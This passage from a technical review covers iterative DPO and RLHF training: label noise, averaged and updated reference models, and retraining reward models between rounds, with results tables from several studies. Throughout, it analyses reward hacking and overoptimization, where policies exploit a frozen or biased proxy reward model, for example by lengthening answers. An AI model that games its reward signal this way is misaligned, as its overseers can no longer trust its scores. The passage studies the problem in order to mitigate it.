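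Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave less room for doubts and qualifications, so cutting length directly makes a model sound more certain. Under both explanations, a policy with well-controlled length gives worse answers. The experiments used GRPO rather than DPO, but the same reward model scored every answer, and the team repeated each setting with four random seeds.

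An alternative to changing the policy's loss is to correct the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model whose scores depend less on length, then uses its rankings with the ordinary DPO loss. It reports higher win rates and better length control than DPO with a length penalty. Unlike a penalty in the loss, this approach can change which answer wins a pair.

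However, a correction that works on a fixed test set may fail on the answers of a newly trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester who only measures scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model from at least two starting policies, then checking correctness along with changes in length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

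## Replacing the reference model each round, with noisy labels

A length bias pushes every round's labels in the same direction. Labels can also be wrong at random, for example when a careless annotator picks the worse answer. In *TPMM-DPO*, Lingling Fu and Yongfu Xue added such random errors to iterative DPO and made each round's policy the next round's reference model. In their main experiment, quality rose in the second round and fell in the third. This fall matters because it happened over full rounds, while the declines in earlier sections mostly came from offline training or very short rounds. However, the frozen reward model probably did not cause it.

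### Three rounds with flipped labels

Fu and Xue fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The first DPO round used 12,000 human-labelled pairs from the same dataset. For the second and third rounds, the policy wrote new answers to the training prompts, and UltraRM-13B, a frozen reward model, ranked them. In every round, Fu and Xue swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs.

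GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 test prompts, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show results for the researchers' remedy, an averaged reference model.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2, replaced reference | Round 3, replaced reference | Round 2, averaged reference | Round 3, averaged reference |
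|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

The run without flips is the ordinary loop with a frozen scorer, and its win rate rose in all three rounds. The gain shrank from 3.8 points in round 2 to 1.9 in round 3, so the win rate might have fallen in a fourth or fifth round.

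With 10% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in round 3, which sampling error alone could explain. But two other measures fell further. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers dropped from 28.7% to 23.4%, and the win rate over the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts, which the policy had not trained on, dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. The round 3 policy was therefore probably worse than the round 2 policy.

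Fu and Xue call this overoptimization and also report a "gold reward" for each policy. However, the gold reward is the score from UltraRM, which also ranked the training answers. This makes it the proxy, so it can't be used to measure a gap between the proxy and true quality. If the policy had learned to exploit UltraRM, this score would have gone up.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model that ranked the policy's answers gave the policy a proxy score of 0.613 after the first round, 0.621 after the second and 0.589 after the third. Quality also fell in the third round, so this was not overoptimization.

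### What random flips do to the DPO loss

Suppose the reward model always labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner, and chance then reverses a share p of the labels. If z is the implicit reward of the higher-scoring answer minus that of the other, the average loss on a pair is

−(1 − p) log σ(z) − p log σ(−z)

The loss is lowest at z = log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 for 10% flips, 0.85 for 30%, zero for 50% and −0.85 for 70%. Without flips, the loss has no minimum, but a little random noise gives the policy a finite target, which should restrain it. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and at 70% they favour the worse answer more often than the better one. This matches the results in the table, where the ordinary policy stays within about a point of the starting model with 50% flips and gets worse every round with 70%.

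Fu and Xue explain the decline at 10% flips by saying that errors accumulate when a policy trained on noisy labels becomes the next reference model. The average loss does not predict this decline. When z is zero, flips multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2p, or 0.8 for 10% flips, so the policy should still improve, only more slowly. A run with 12,000 pairs per round may differ from the average because the policy can memorise individual wrong labels, and replacing the reference would then carry those errors into the next round. The experiment did not test for memorisation.

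Random flips also don't closely resemble a frozen reward model's mistakes, because new flips each round tend to cancel out, while the frozen model overrates the same kinds of answers every time.

By the same formula, a larger DPO beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, contrary to a remark in *TPMM-DPO* that a large beta may let it move too far. The gap z is beta times the change in the two answers' log-probability ratio, so reaching a z of 2.2 requires a change of 22 when beta is 0.1 but only 4.4 when beta is 0.5. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the relation correctly and adds that a small beta can make training unstable or prone to reward hacking. A larger beta does multiply the gradient, but the AdamW optimizer that Fu and Xue used rescales gradients and largely cancels a constant factor.

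Label noise can hurt even when the reference model never changes. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped. The quality of ordinary DPO fell steadily as the share of flipped labels grew.

If developers know the flip rate ε, they can correct for it with rDPO (robust DPO). Write L for the loss on the pair as labelled and L′ for the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss is

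((1 − ε)·L − ε·L′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero and the labels are completely random, so no correction can recover the preferences. In Fu and Xue's experiment, rDPO reached a win rate of 65.9% with 10% flips, compared with 63.9% for ordinary iterative DPO without flips. The correction at best restores the clean loss, so it should not beat training on clean labels. Differences of 2 points in these results may come from chance or from details of the setup.

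Luo and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need the flip rate. Their method gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A pair keeps its full weight if the policy's implicit reward agrees with the label and loses weight if the implicit reward strongly contradicts it. A pair weighted below one half pushes the policy against its label. This suits random flips, which conflict with what the policy learns from the other pairs. The method would probably miss a frozen reward model's repeated mistakes, since a policy trained on them learns to agree with them.

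### An average of earlier policies as the reference

The remedy in *TPMM-DPO* replaces the latest policy as reference model with a weighted average of all policies so far:

θ_ref = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Tθ_T

Here θ_t is the full set of network weights after round t, and the coefficients α_t are positive and add up to one. Fu and Xue keep all the old policies frozen and learn only the coefficients, by minimising

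−E[log σ(β(log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)))] − λH(α)

The first term favours an average that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. H(α) is the entropy of the coefficients, −Σα_t log α_t, which is highest when they are all equal. The entropy term discourages putting all the weight on one policy, and λ sets its strength.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the averaged reference raised the round 3 win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% and the length-controlled win rate from 23.4% to 38.8%. A plain average with equal coefficients also avoided the fall, reaching 63.7% and 31.6%. Learned coefficients did best with λ at 0.1. The win rate was 63.0% with λ at zero, where the coefficients tended to collapse onto one policy, and 64.8% with λ at 0.5, where they were nearly equal. Fu and Xue appear to have chosen λ by the same win rates that they report, so 68.4% is probably slightly too high.

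The remedy fails with 50% and 70% flips, where the policies end at 50.1%, no better than the starting model, and 46.4%, which is worse. Averaging cannot restore information missing from the labels, and if the coefficients are learned from the same flipped pairs, training with 70% flips favors an average that ranks answers in the wrong order. Still, 46.4% is better than the 42.8% for the replaced reference, perhaps because an average that includes early policies limits how far the policy moves, even in the wrong direction.

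Slower movement cannot explain the gains on clean labels, though. Without flips, the averaged reference added 6.9 points in round 3, nearly as much as the 8.7 it added with 10% flips. The ordinary run was still improving then, so a slower version should have scored lower. The averaged reference must therefore help in some way besides limiting noise. Averaging the weights of several networks often produces a better model than any one of them, and a better model may also be a better reference, but no experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

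### Updating the reference during a single run

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that moving the reference model towards the policy during training reduces overoptimization. Their method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), trains offline on a fixed set of pairs and has two forms:

- **Hard update.** Every τ training steps, a copy of the current policy replaces the reference model.
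- **Soft update.** The new reference is α times the policy's weights plus 1 − α times the old reference's weights. Here α is a constant that the developer chooses.

DPO's updates shrink as the gap z between the preferred and rejected answers grows. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that if training has begun to lower the probabilities of both answers, these shrinking updates make the decline hard to reverse, and that the lost probability goes to answers outside the data. Replacing the reference model resets z to zero and restores the updates to full size.

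They tested this on the artificial task from Rafailov and colleagues. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO again moved some probability to sequences outside the preference pair. With a hard update every 8 steps or a soft update with α = 0.6, those other sequences became less likely and the preferred sequence became more likely. The task has a single, correct label, so following it more closely can only help.

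On real text, the results depended on how often the reference changed. The team trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and used GPT-4 to compare TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on 500 prompts. With a hard update every 512 steps, TR-DPO won 41.8% of comparisons, lost 34.2% and tied the rest. With an update every 64 steps, it won 29.6% and lost 51.0%. A full run had about 1,256 steps, so the better setting replaced the reference twice and the worse one 19 times. In a larger model with 6.9 billion parameters, soft updates lost to ordinary DPO on both dialogues and summaries.

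The description of the soft update is hard to reconcile with these results. Gorbatovski and colleagues say they apply it at every step. With α at 0.6, the reference would then trail the policy by less than one step on average and barely restrain it. Yet even replacing the reference only every 64 steps was harmful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula but applies it only once every fixed number of steps, which would fit the results better.

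The team also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in two settings. In the first, which used existing UltraFeedback answers, hard updates raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. In the second, the starting policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and PairRM, a frozen ranker, picked the best and worst. This setup is close to one round of iterative DPO. The gain was much smaller, from 40.3% to 42.8%, and the Arena-Hard score hardly changed (32.6% and 32.4%). The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9.3 points, so the updates probably made answers longer as well as better. For ordinary DPO, the team used published scores instead of training their own baseline.

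The best evidence for TR-DPO comes from comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the original model. The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with several values of DPO beta, and GPT-4 graded the answers on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, all methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, ordinary DPO's scores declined first, while TR-DPO's scores peaked higher and fell less.

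The drift formula from the first section predicts that three rounds at a beta of 0.03 should give the same policy as one round at 0.01. Ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.01 did move about as far as TR-DPO with a beta of 0.03 and two hard updates. But the two policies differed, so how a policy reaches a given distance evidently matters in real training. The TR-DPO policy had better scores and gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data, which suggests that less probability had shifted to unseen answers.

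Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar result with an explicit proxy reward. Resetting the reference model during reinforcement learning gave a higher true reward than keeping it fixed and lowering the KL penalty, although the two are equivalent in the ideal case. Resets led the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its weights barely affect the proxy score, and the reward model was more accurate there. Their theory does not rule out a flat region in which the reward model is consistently wrong.

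### How much each kind of reference slows the drift

The drift formula also extends to averaged references. In the ideal case, a policy has the form π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k·r(x, y)/β), and each round produces a policy whose k is 1 higher than its reference model's. If log-probabilities, apart from the normalising constant, are linear in the network's weights, averaging the weights averages the values of k. For a real network this is only an approximation. The table gives k after T rounds.

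| Reference for the next round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half starting policy, half latest policy | 1.75 | 2.00 | approaches 2 |
| Equal average of all policies so far | 1.83 | 2.93 | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T |
| Soft update with α = 0.6 after each round | 2.2 | 6.4 | 1 + 0.6(T − 1) |
| Latest policy | 3 | 10 | T |

With an equal average, the policy drifts about as far in ten rounds as it does in three with full replacement, but the drift still has no upper limit. In the three-answer example, the true value after three rounds would be 0.37 with an equal average and −0.34 with full replacement. After ten rounds with the average, it would be −0.28. The soft update slows drift less because the starting policy's share shrinks by 60% each round. Only a reference that keeps a fixed share of the starting policy, or all of it, limits k.

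*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reaches the same qualitative conclusion for diffusion models. A moving-average reference slows drift, but without an explicit anchor to the initial model, repeated updates still tend to concentrate the policy on whatever the reward model scores highest.

Whether a ceiling is desirable depends on the labels. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared a fixed reference with one replaced each round, over three rounds of iterative DPO on mathematics, with labels based on whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.5% to 79.9% with the fixed reference and to 83.9% with the replaced one. The fixed run used only one beta, 0.1. By the formula, it would have needed a beta of about 0.033 to move as far as the replaced run, so a fixed reference might have done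 better with a smaller beta.

When the reference model was replaced each round, a beta of 0.1 also beat both 0.01 and 0.5. The smallest beta gave the largest gain in the first round but smaller gains later, probably because the policy's answers became too similar to provide useful pairs. Even with accurate labels, changing the policy too much in one round can reduce the gain from the next.

Drift can also compound without any reward model or random errors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran DPO in cycles, always preferring the latest policy's answers to the original model's. When each cycle started from the latest policy and used it as the reference, the trait often grew stronger until it reached an extreme. When each cycle went back to the original model,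 the trait mostly did not grow. Going back reset both the policy and the reference, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that the effects of a consistent preference can build up over rounds, which is the main danger from a frozen reward model's systematic errors.

### Why the two papers can both be right

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared a moving reference with a fixed one, whereas Fu and Xue compared a replaced reference with an averaged one. Fu and Xue report no run with a fixed reference, so their results don't show that replacing the reference caused the decline. A moving reference could beat a fixed one, and an averaged one could beat both. Without added noise, Fu and Xue's policy with a replaced reference also improved in every round.

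The source of the answers also affects how much TR-DPO helps. Training on a fixed dataset can shift probability to answers outside it. TR-DPO seems to reduce this shift, but iterative DPO already partly corrects it by ranking fresh samples. This is consistent with TR-DPO's small gain on answers that the starting policy wrote itself. However, once the reward model has ranked fresh samples wrongly, moving the reference lets the policy move further toward the answers it wrongly preferred.

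The number of updates is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both papers replaced the reference twice in the relevant runs. The intervals between updates are harder to compare because the result depends on the unit. Fu and Xue's rounds had 12,000 pairs, compared with about 65,500 in TR-DPO's better dialogue setting and 8,200 in the harmful one. But Fu and Xue used much smaller batches, so their rounds lasted 1,500 training steps, compared with 512 in TR-DPO's better setting. No single interval suits every model, either. On the Llama model trained on existing answers, TR-DPO did best with an update every 32 steps, or about 4,100 pairs, while *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes rounds of about 160,000 prompts with a new reference each time.

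Fu and Xue also do not report the KL divergence from the starting model. Their policy might have declined in round 3 because it had moved too far from that model, or because noisy labels had made it worse at the same distance. An averaged reference could fix the first problem by keeping the policy closer to the starting model, in which case a fixed reference or a larger beta might work as well. To find out, researchers would need to run the loop with fixed, replaced and averaged references, using the same frozen reward model and no artificially flipped labels. They would then need to compare the policies at equal KL divergence, using a judge that played no part in the ranking.

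## Retraining the reward model between rounds

An averaged reference model slows the policy's drift but leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. Retraining the reward model can correct them. Between rounds, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train the reward model on them and use the new version to rank the next round's pairs. Comparing this loop with one that keeps the reward model frozen shows how much harm freezing does.

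### Retraining at Anthropic and Meta

Large developers retrained their reward models before DPO existed. In 2022, Anthropic trained a chat assistant with reinforcement learning and updated both the policy and the reward model about once a week with new human comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Anthropic with using this approach first. Its reward models had been poorly calibrated at high scores, meaning the gap between two scores no longer matched how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer. Anthropic blamed a shortage of training data in that range. In each iteration it also restarted the policy from the supervised model, a language model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained on preferences.

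Meta followed a similar routine for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators compared answers in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, they compared answers from the latest model to keep the reward model accurate on that model's answers.

By 2024, Meta had moved to DPO for Llama 3 and ran six rounds. In each round, it trained the reward model on all available human comparisons and ran DPO mainly on the most recent ones. The reward model selected answers for supervised fine-tuning, but people labelled the DPO pairs. Because DPO never trained on the reward model's rankings, Llama 3 is weak evidence of how a frozen reward model would have behaved.

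### A controlled test over four iterations

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated this practice with instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Each iteration had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
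2. A new proxy trained on the comparisons, always starting from the same initial weights.
3. PPO trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

They ran four iterations and repeated most settings with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they tested the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions and plotted its average proxy and gold scores against its KL divergence.

Averages can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most once the policy starts to write them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

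MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(p, g)]

Here p and p′ are proxy scores, g and g′ are gold scores, and k measures the similarity between two scores, which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. MMD is zero if the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution. MMD rose at high KL divergence in every iteration, and fastest in the first.

However, MMD does not depend on which answer received which score. If a proxy gave four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the gold model gave them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score distributions would match even though the proxy ranked every pair wrongly. A low MMD is therefore weaker evidence of a good reward model than high label accuracy.

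In the first iteration, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. The KL penalty did almost nothing to prevent this, since its coefficient of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.02 points there. After four iterations, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each retraining, but most methods gained little after the third iteration. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth iteration under every setting.

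The first proxy was probably weak, since it was trained on 1,000 comparisons and Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. That left plenty of room for retraining to improve it. A developer who starts with a strong reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons would probably gain less from each retraining.

Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues draw on the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive. In this theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it was used to train would leave it unchanged. Retraining provably converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally violates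 this condition, and DPO can too. In the closed-form solution, raising an answer's score by 0.3 points multiplies its odds by exp(0.3/β), which is about 20 when β is 0.1 and about 10 trillion when β is 0.01.

### Which comparisons to keep

By the fourth iteration, there were four sets of 1,000 comparisons, each from a different policy. Wolf and colleagues trained the proxy on the latest set alone, on all 4,000 comparisons, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all four sets. All three did far better than the first iteration. Training on all 4,000 gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and using all the available data was already ahead in the second iteration. Sampling was slightly better than using the latest set alone. Choosing the sample so that each instruction appeared exactly once made little difference.

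In the run that used only the latest set, the fourth proxy trained on exactly as many comparisons as the first, so its improvement must come from newer data rather than more data. Keeping all the sets helped further, but the reason is harder to identify because that proxy had both four times as many comparisons and a wider range of answers. A proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model would have separated these two effects.

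If the policy restarts from the supervised model, there is a good reason to keep old comparisons. During training, the policy's answers again shift from the supervised model's to the latest policy's, and the reward model has to rank answers across that whole range. Comparisons from the latest policy cover only the end of it. Keeping the old comparisons requires no new labels, but it increases the reward model's training over four iterations from 4,000 comparisons to 10,000, counting each comparison once for every reward model trained on it.

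### Combining successive reward models

Four iterations also produce four reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared using only the latest model with three ways of combining all four: taking the mean of their scores, taking the minimum score, and averaging their weights into a single model. Unlike the members of a usual ensemble, these models don't all train on the same dataset.

With the 70-million-parameter proxies, the combinations did about as well as the latest proxy alone, and none matched a proxy trained on all the data. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved the most, and by the fourth iteration they came close to a proxy trained on all the data. Both require running every reward model on every answer, whereas averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

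Taking the mean dilutes the newest model's corrections. In the three-answer example from the first section, suppose that three old reward models give the bad answer C 2 points and a retrained one gives it the correct −3. The mean is 0.75, only just below the 1 point for the good answer B. The minimum is −3, so a single correct model can stop the policy from pursuing C. But the minimum also keeps any score that an old model set too low, and it requires all the models to use the same zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure.

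### Restarting from the supervised model

The last choice was where each iteration's policy should begin. Wolf and colleagues restarted it from the supervised model, continued from the latest policy, or used a compromise called linear interpolation towards initialisation (LITI):

start_k = (1 − η) · start_(k−1) + η · policy_(k−1)

Here start_k is the policy's initial weights in iteration k, and η is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the same kind of average as the soft update in TR-DPO, except that it updates the policy as well as the reference model.

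Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust. Policies that continued from the latest policy overoptimized again in the second iteration, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The proxies for these runs were trained on a sample from all iterations, and policies that restarted under the same data strategy improved every time. LITI improved steadily on average, but it could not recover the seeds that had badly overoptimized. It benefited greatly from the larger proxy, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or outperform restarting after more iterations.

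They attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety. The three-answer example shows why variety matters. Suppose developers keep the reward model frozen for some number of rounds, with β at 1 and each policy becoming the next reference model, and then switch to a perfect reward model. The table gives the true value before and after one ideal round with the perfect model.

| Policy that starts the corrected round | P(B) | P(C) | True value before | True value after |
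|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 39% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| After 3 rounds with the frozen model | 63% | 32% | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| After 10 rounds with the frozen model | 0.2% | 99.8% | −2.99 | −2.65 |

After three bad rounds, continuing is better than restarting, because the policy has also learned to prefer B to A and one good round removes most of C. After ten bad rounds, restarting is far better. Even the figure of −2.65 holds only if training compares B with C often enough for the policy to learn from the comparison. Only about 1 in 70 batches of eight answers from this policy would contain a B. The other batches would be almost all copies of C, and the perfect reward model would have nothing to rank above them.

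Restarting therefore protects against severe damage at the cost of discarding real progress, which is the limitation that Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge.

### From PPO to DPO

The findings about reward-model data should carry over to iterative DPO, since the reward model learns the same way whichever method trains the policy. Keeping all the comparisons is a sensible default with either method. The case for combining reward models is weaker because the results depended on the size of the proxy, even within this one study.

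The advice to restart applies less easily to iterative DPO. PPO generates new answers throughout training, so a restart requires only more computation. Iterative DPO trains on pairs that the latest policy generated, so a restarted policy would have to either train on another policy's answers, which Tang and colleagues found much less useful, or generate new ones and repeat the earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues also trained with almost no penalty until the gold score collapsed. A DPO run that stops each round early may never lose enough variety to need a restart.

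Continuing from a collapsed policy should be at least as dangerous in DPO, because pairs of nearly identical answers teach the policy little. A developer who finds that quality has fallen would do better to return to a checkpoint from before the fall than to rely on a new reward model to repair the policy.

### Frozen and updated scorers in iterative DPO

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It compares iterative DPO using a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model with a version that updated the reward model once, between the first and second rounds. Both runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback prompts, divided into three parts. The frozen run used all three parts for DPO, while the other used two for DPO and one to update the reward model.

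| | Frozen: AlpacaEval 2 | Frozen: Arena-Hard | Updated: AlpacaEval 2 | Updated: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.1 | 20.6 | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Round 1 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Round 2 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 54.1 | 38.4 |
| Round 3 | 47.2 | 34.7 | – | – |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. After two rounds, the run with the updated reward model led the frozen run by 10.7 points, but it had already led by 4.8 points after the first round, when both runs used the original reward model. The frozen run had a lower learning rate, and the other run used the best of several saved checkpoints in each round. The second-round gains, 15.7 points with the updated reward model and 9.8 with the frozen one, are a fairer comparison, although these training differences could have affected them too.

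Shi and colleagues report that they used the lower learning rate because, at a higher one, the frozen run got worse in its final round. They give no scores for that attempt and don't say whether the proxy score kept rising, so the decline may or may not have been overoptimization. Still, they report that quality declined in full rounds of iterative DPO with a frozen reward model and no artificial label noise.

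Shi and colleagues updated the reward model without new human labels. After a DPO round, the old and new policies answered the same prompts. The method labelled the new policy's answer as the winner without checking it, but discarded the pair if the new answer scored more than one standard deviation below the old one. The researchers also added pairs that the original reward model had ranked.

This is a risky way to correct a reward model, because no outside evidence of quality enters the loop. If a round makes the policy worse in a way that the reward model scores highly, training on the new labels pushes those scores even higher. In the three-answer example, the new labels would mostly reward C. The method depends on earlier rounds having improved the policy, and Shi and colleagues accept that unlimited iterations could lead to overoptimization.

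Even so, the new comparisons appear to have helped. When the team updated the reward model only on pairs it had ranked itself, the policy's final scores fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, almost exactly to the frozen run's level. The updated reward models also worked better for training a different policy, Mistral-7B. One round of DPO gave it a length-controlled win rate of 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. Since the updates had used answers from Llama, the reward model must have improved in general rather than adapted to Mistral's answers. The raw win rate rose by more, from 42.8% to 51.0%, so part of the benefit may be longer answers.

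Shi and colleagues also tried a second full pass through the data, restarting both the policy and the reward model from their original weights and using the first-pass models only to supply new training pairs. Both models improved further, which suggests that restarting can work with DPO despite the mismatch between the policy and the pairs.

*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) updated the scorer every round in a very different task, using DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to insert advertisements into chat answers. The scorer predicted clicks by users simulated with another language model. Both the scorer's accuracy and the policy's performance improved over the rounds. Even with the updates, the final policy earned 170.86 per query, well short of the 223.30 earned by a policy trained directly on the simulated clicks. With half as much data for the scorer, revenue dropped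 to 130.21. The experiment had no run with a frozen scorer, so it does not show how much of the revenue depended on the updates.

### Three rounds of mathematics

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, retrained a process reward model during three rounds of DPO on mathematics. This type of model scores every step of a solution, and they gave each solution the score of its weakest step. Before the first round and after each one, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, generated solutions to the problems in the MATH training set. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, graded every step, given the reference answer. The researchers trained the reward model on these grades, then used it to select the best and worst solutions for the next round of DPO.

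The table gives the policy's accuracy on four benchmarks and the scorer's result on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions.

| Round | GSM8K | MATH500 | Gaokao | Minerva | Average | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 64.2 | 55.6 | 20.6 | 56.7 | 73.6 |
| 1 | 90.8 | 71.8 | 61.6 | 26.5 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 73.0 | 63.4 | 28.7 | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 62.6 | 34.2 | 65.8 | 80.0 |

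The policy and the scorer improved together, but this doesn't show that retraining the scorer caused the policy's gains. The policy gained 6.0 of its 9.1 points in the first round, which used the original scorer. Only the second and third rounds used retrained scorers to choose the pairs, and no run kept the original scorer throughout.

The scorer's own improvement was also uneven. Its score rose from 66.4 to 83.8 on GSM8K problems and from 72.9 to 81.1 on MATH problems, but hardly changed on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Its scores on incorrect solutions to those olympiad-level problems rose, while its scores on correct ones fell by about 10 points, so it may have just become more likely to label any solution incorrect. The paper presents these as F1 scores, but some of the values are impossible for a binary classifier and look more like plain accuracies.

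Tu and colleagues ran a better test of retraining by applying an old and a new scorer to the same policy's solutions. They sampled 16, 64 or 256 solutions per problem and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the scorer. The new scorer gave a better result than the previous round's in 29 of 36 comparisons and a worse one in 4. But the gains were small. With 64 solutions, the average over the four benchmarks rose by about 0.5 points after the first round, 0.4 after the second and 0.2 after the third. The old scorer was only one round out of date, and a vote among many solutions often reaches the same answer whatever the weights, so these gains may understate the harm of training on the original scorer for three rounds.

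Tu and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. They used high-scoring solutions with wrong final answers as the rejected responses in DPO pairs, so training made the policy less likely to write such solutions. In a single round, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 62.8 to 64.0, but it made almost no difference to a smaller Qwen model or to Llama 3.1 8B.

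In a separate six-round run on a mathematics model, an automatic check of the final answer replaced the reward model. The policy's average on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2, but performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds, and the team raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions. A plateau in iterative DPO therefore does not by itself show that the reward model is out of date, since one can occur even when an exact check supplies the labels.

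### The cost of fresh labels

Shi and colleagues designed their method to avoid the repeated human labelling behind Llama 2, which they consider too laborious to scale. If a strong judge model labelled pairs for 12 cents each instead, the 1,000 comparisons in each of Wolf and colleagues' iterations would cost $120. Labelling one pair for each of the 20,000 prompts in a round of Dong and colleagues' recipe would cost $2,400. Human labels would probably cost more and delay the next round.

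*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model on older, labelled answers, then adapts it during PPO training using unlabelled answers sampled from the latest policy. With this method, the policy's true reward improved faster than in ordinary training. The adaptation can help a reward model apply what it has learned to unfamiliar wording, but it cannot supply a judgment missing from the original labels.

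Some scorers may not need retraining. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic, a model that predicts whether a solution will be correct, replaced the automatic checker in reinforcement learning. Over 310 steps, its ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones showed no significant trend. The steepest decline was 0.006 per 100 steps on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, this result covers only the runs the paper calls healthy. Runs that used the critic's continuous score as the reward all declined later in training, as the policy exploited a remaining length bias. A developer could first label a small random sample of the policy's latest answers, then fully retrain the scorer only if its accuracy on that sample has dropped.

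### Errors that labellers share

Retraining brings the reward model closer to the labellers' judgments, including their mistakes. If each labeller independently gets 30% of pairs wrong, a majority vote of five is wrong on about 16%, and more votes reduce this further. If they all get the same 30% wrong, neither extra votes nor extra rounds correct the errors. In the three-answer example, C might contain a confident false claim that labellers have no time to check. They would prefer C to B every time, each new reward model would score C too highly, and the policy would get worse, as it did with the frozen reward model.

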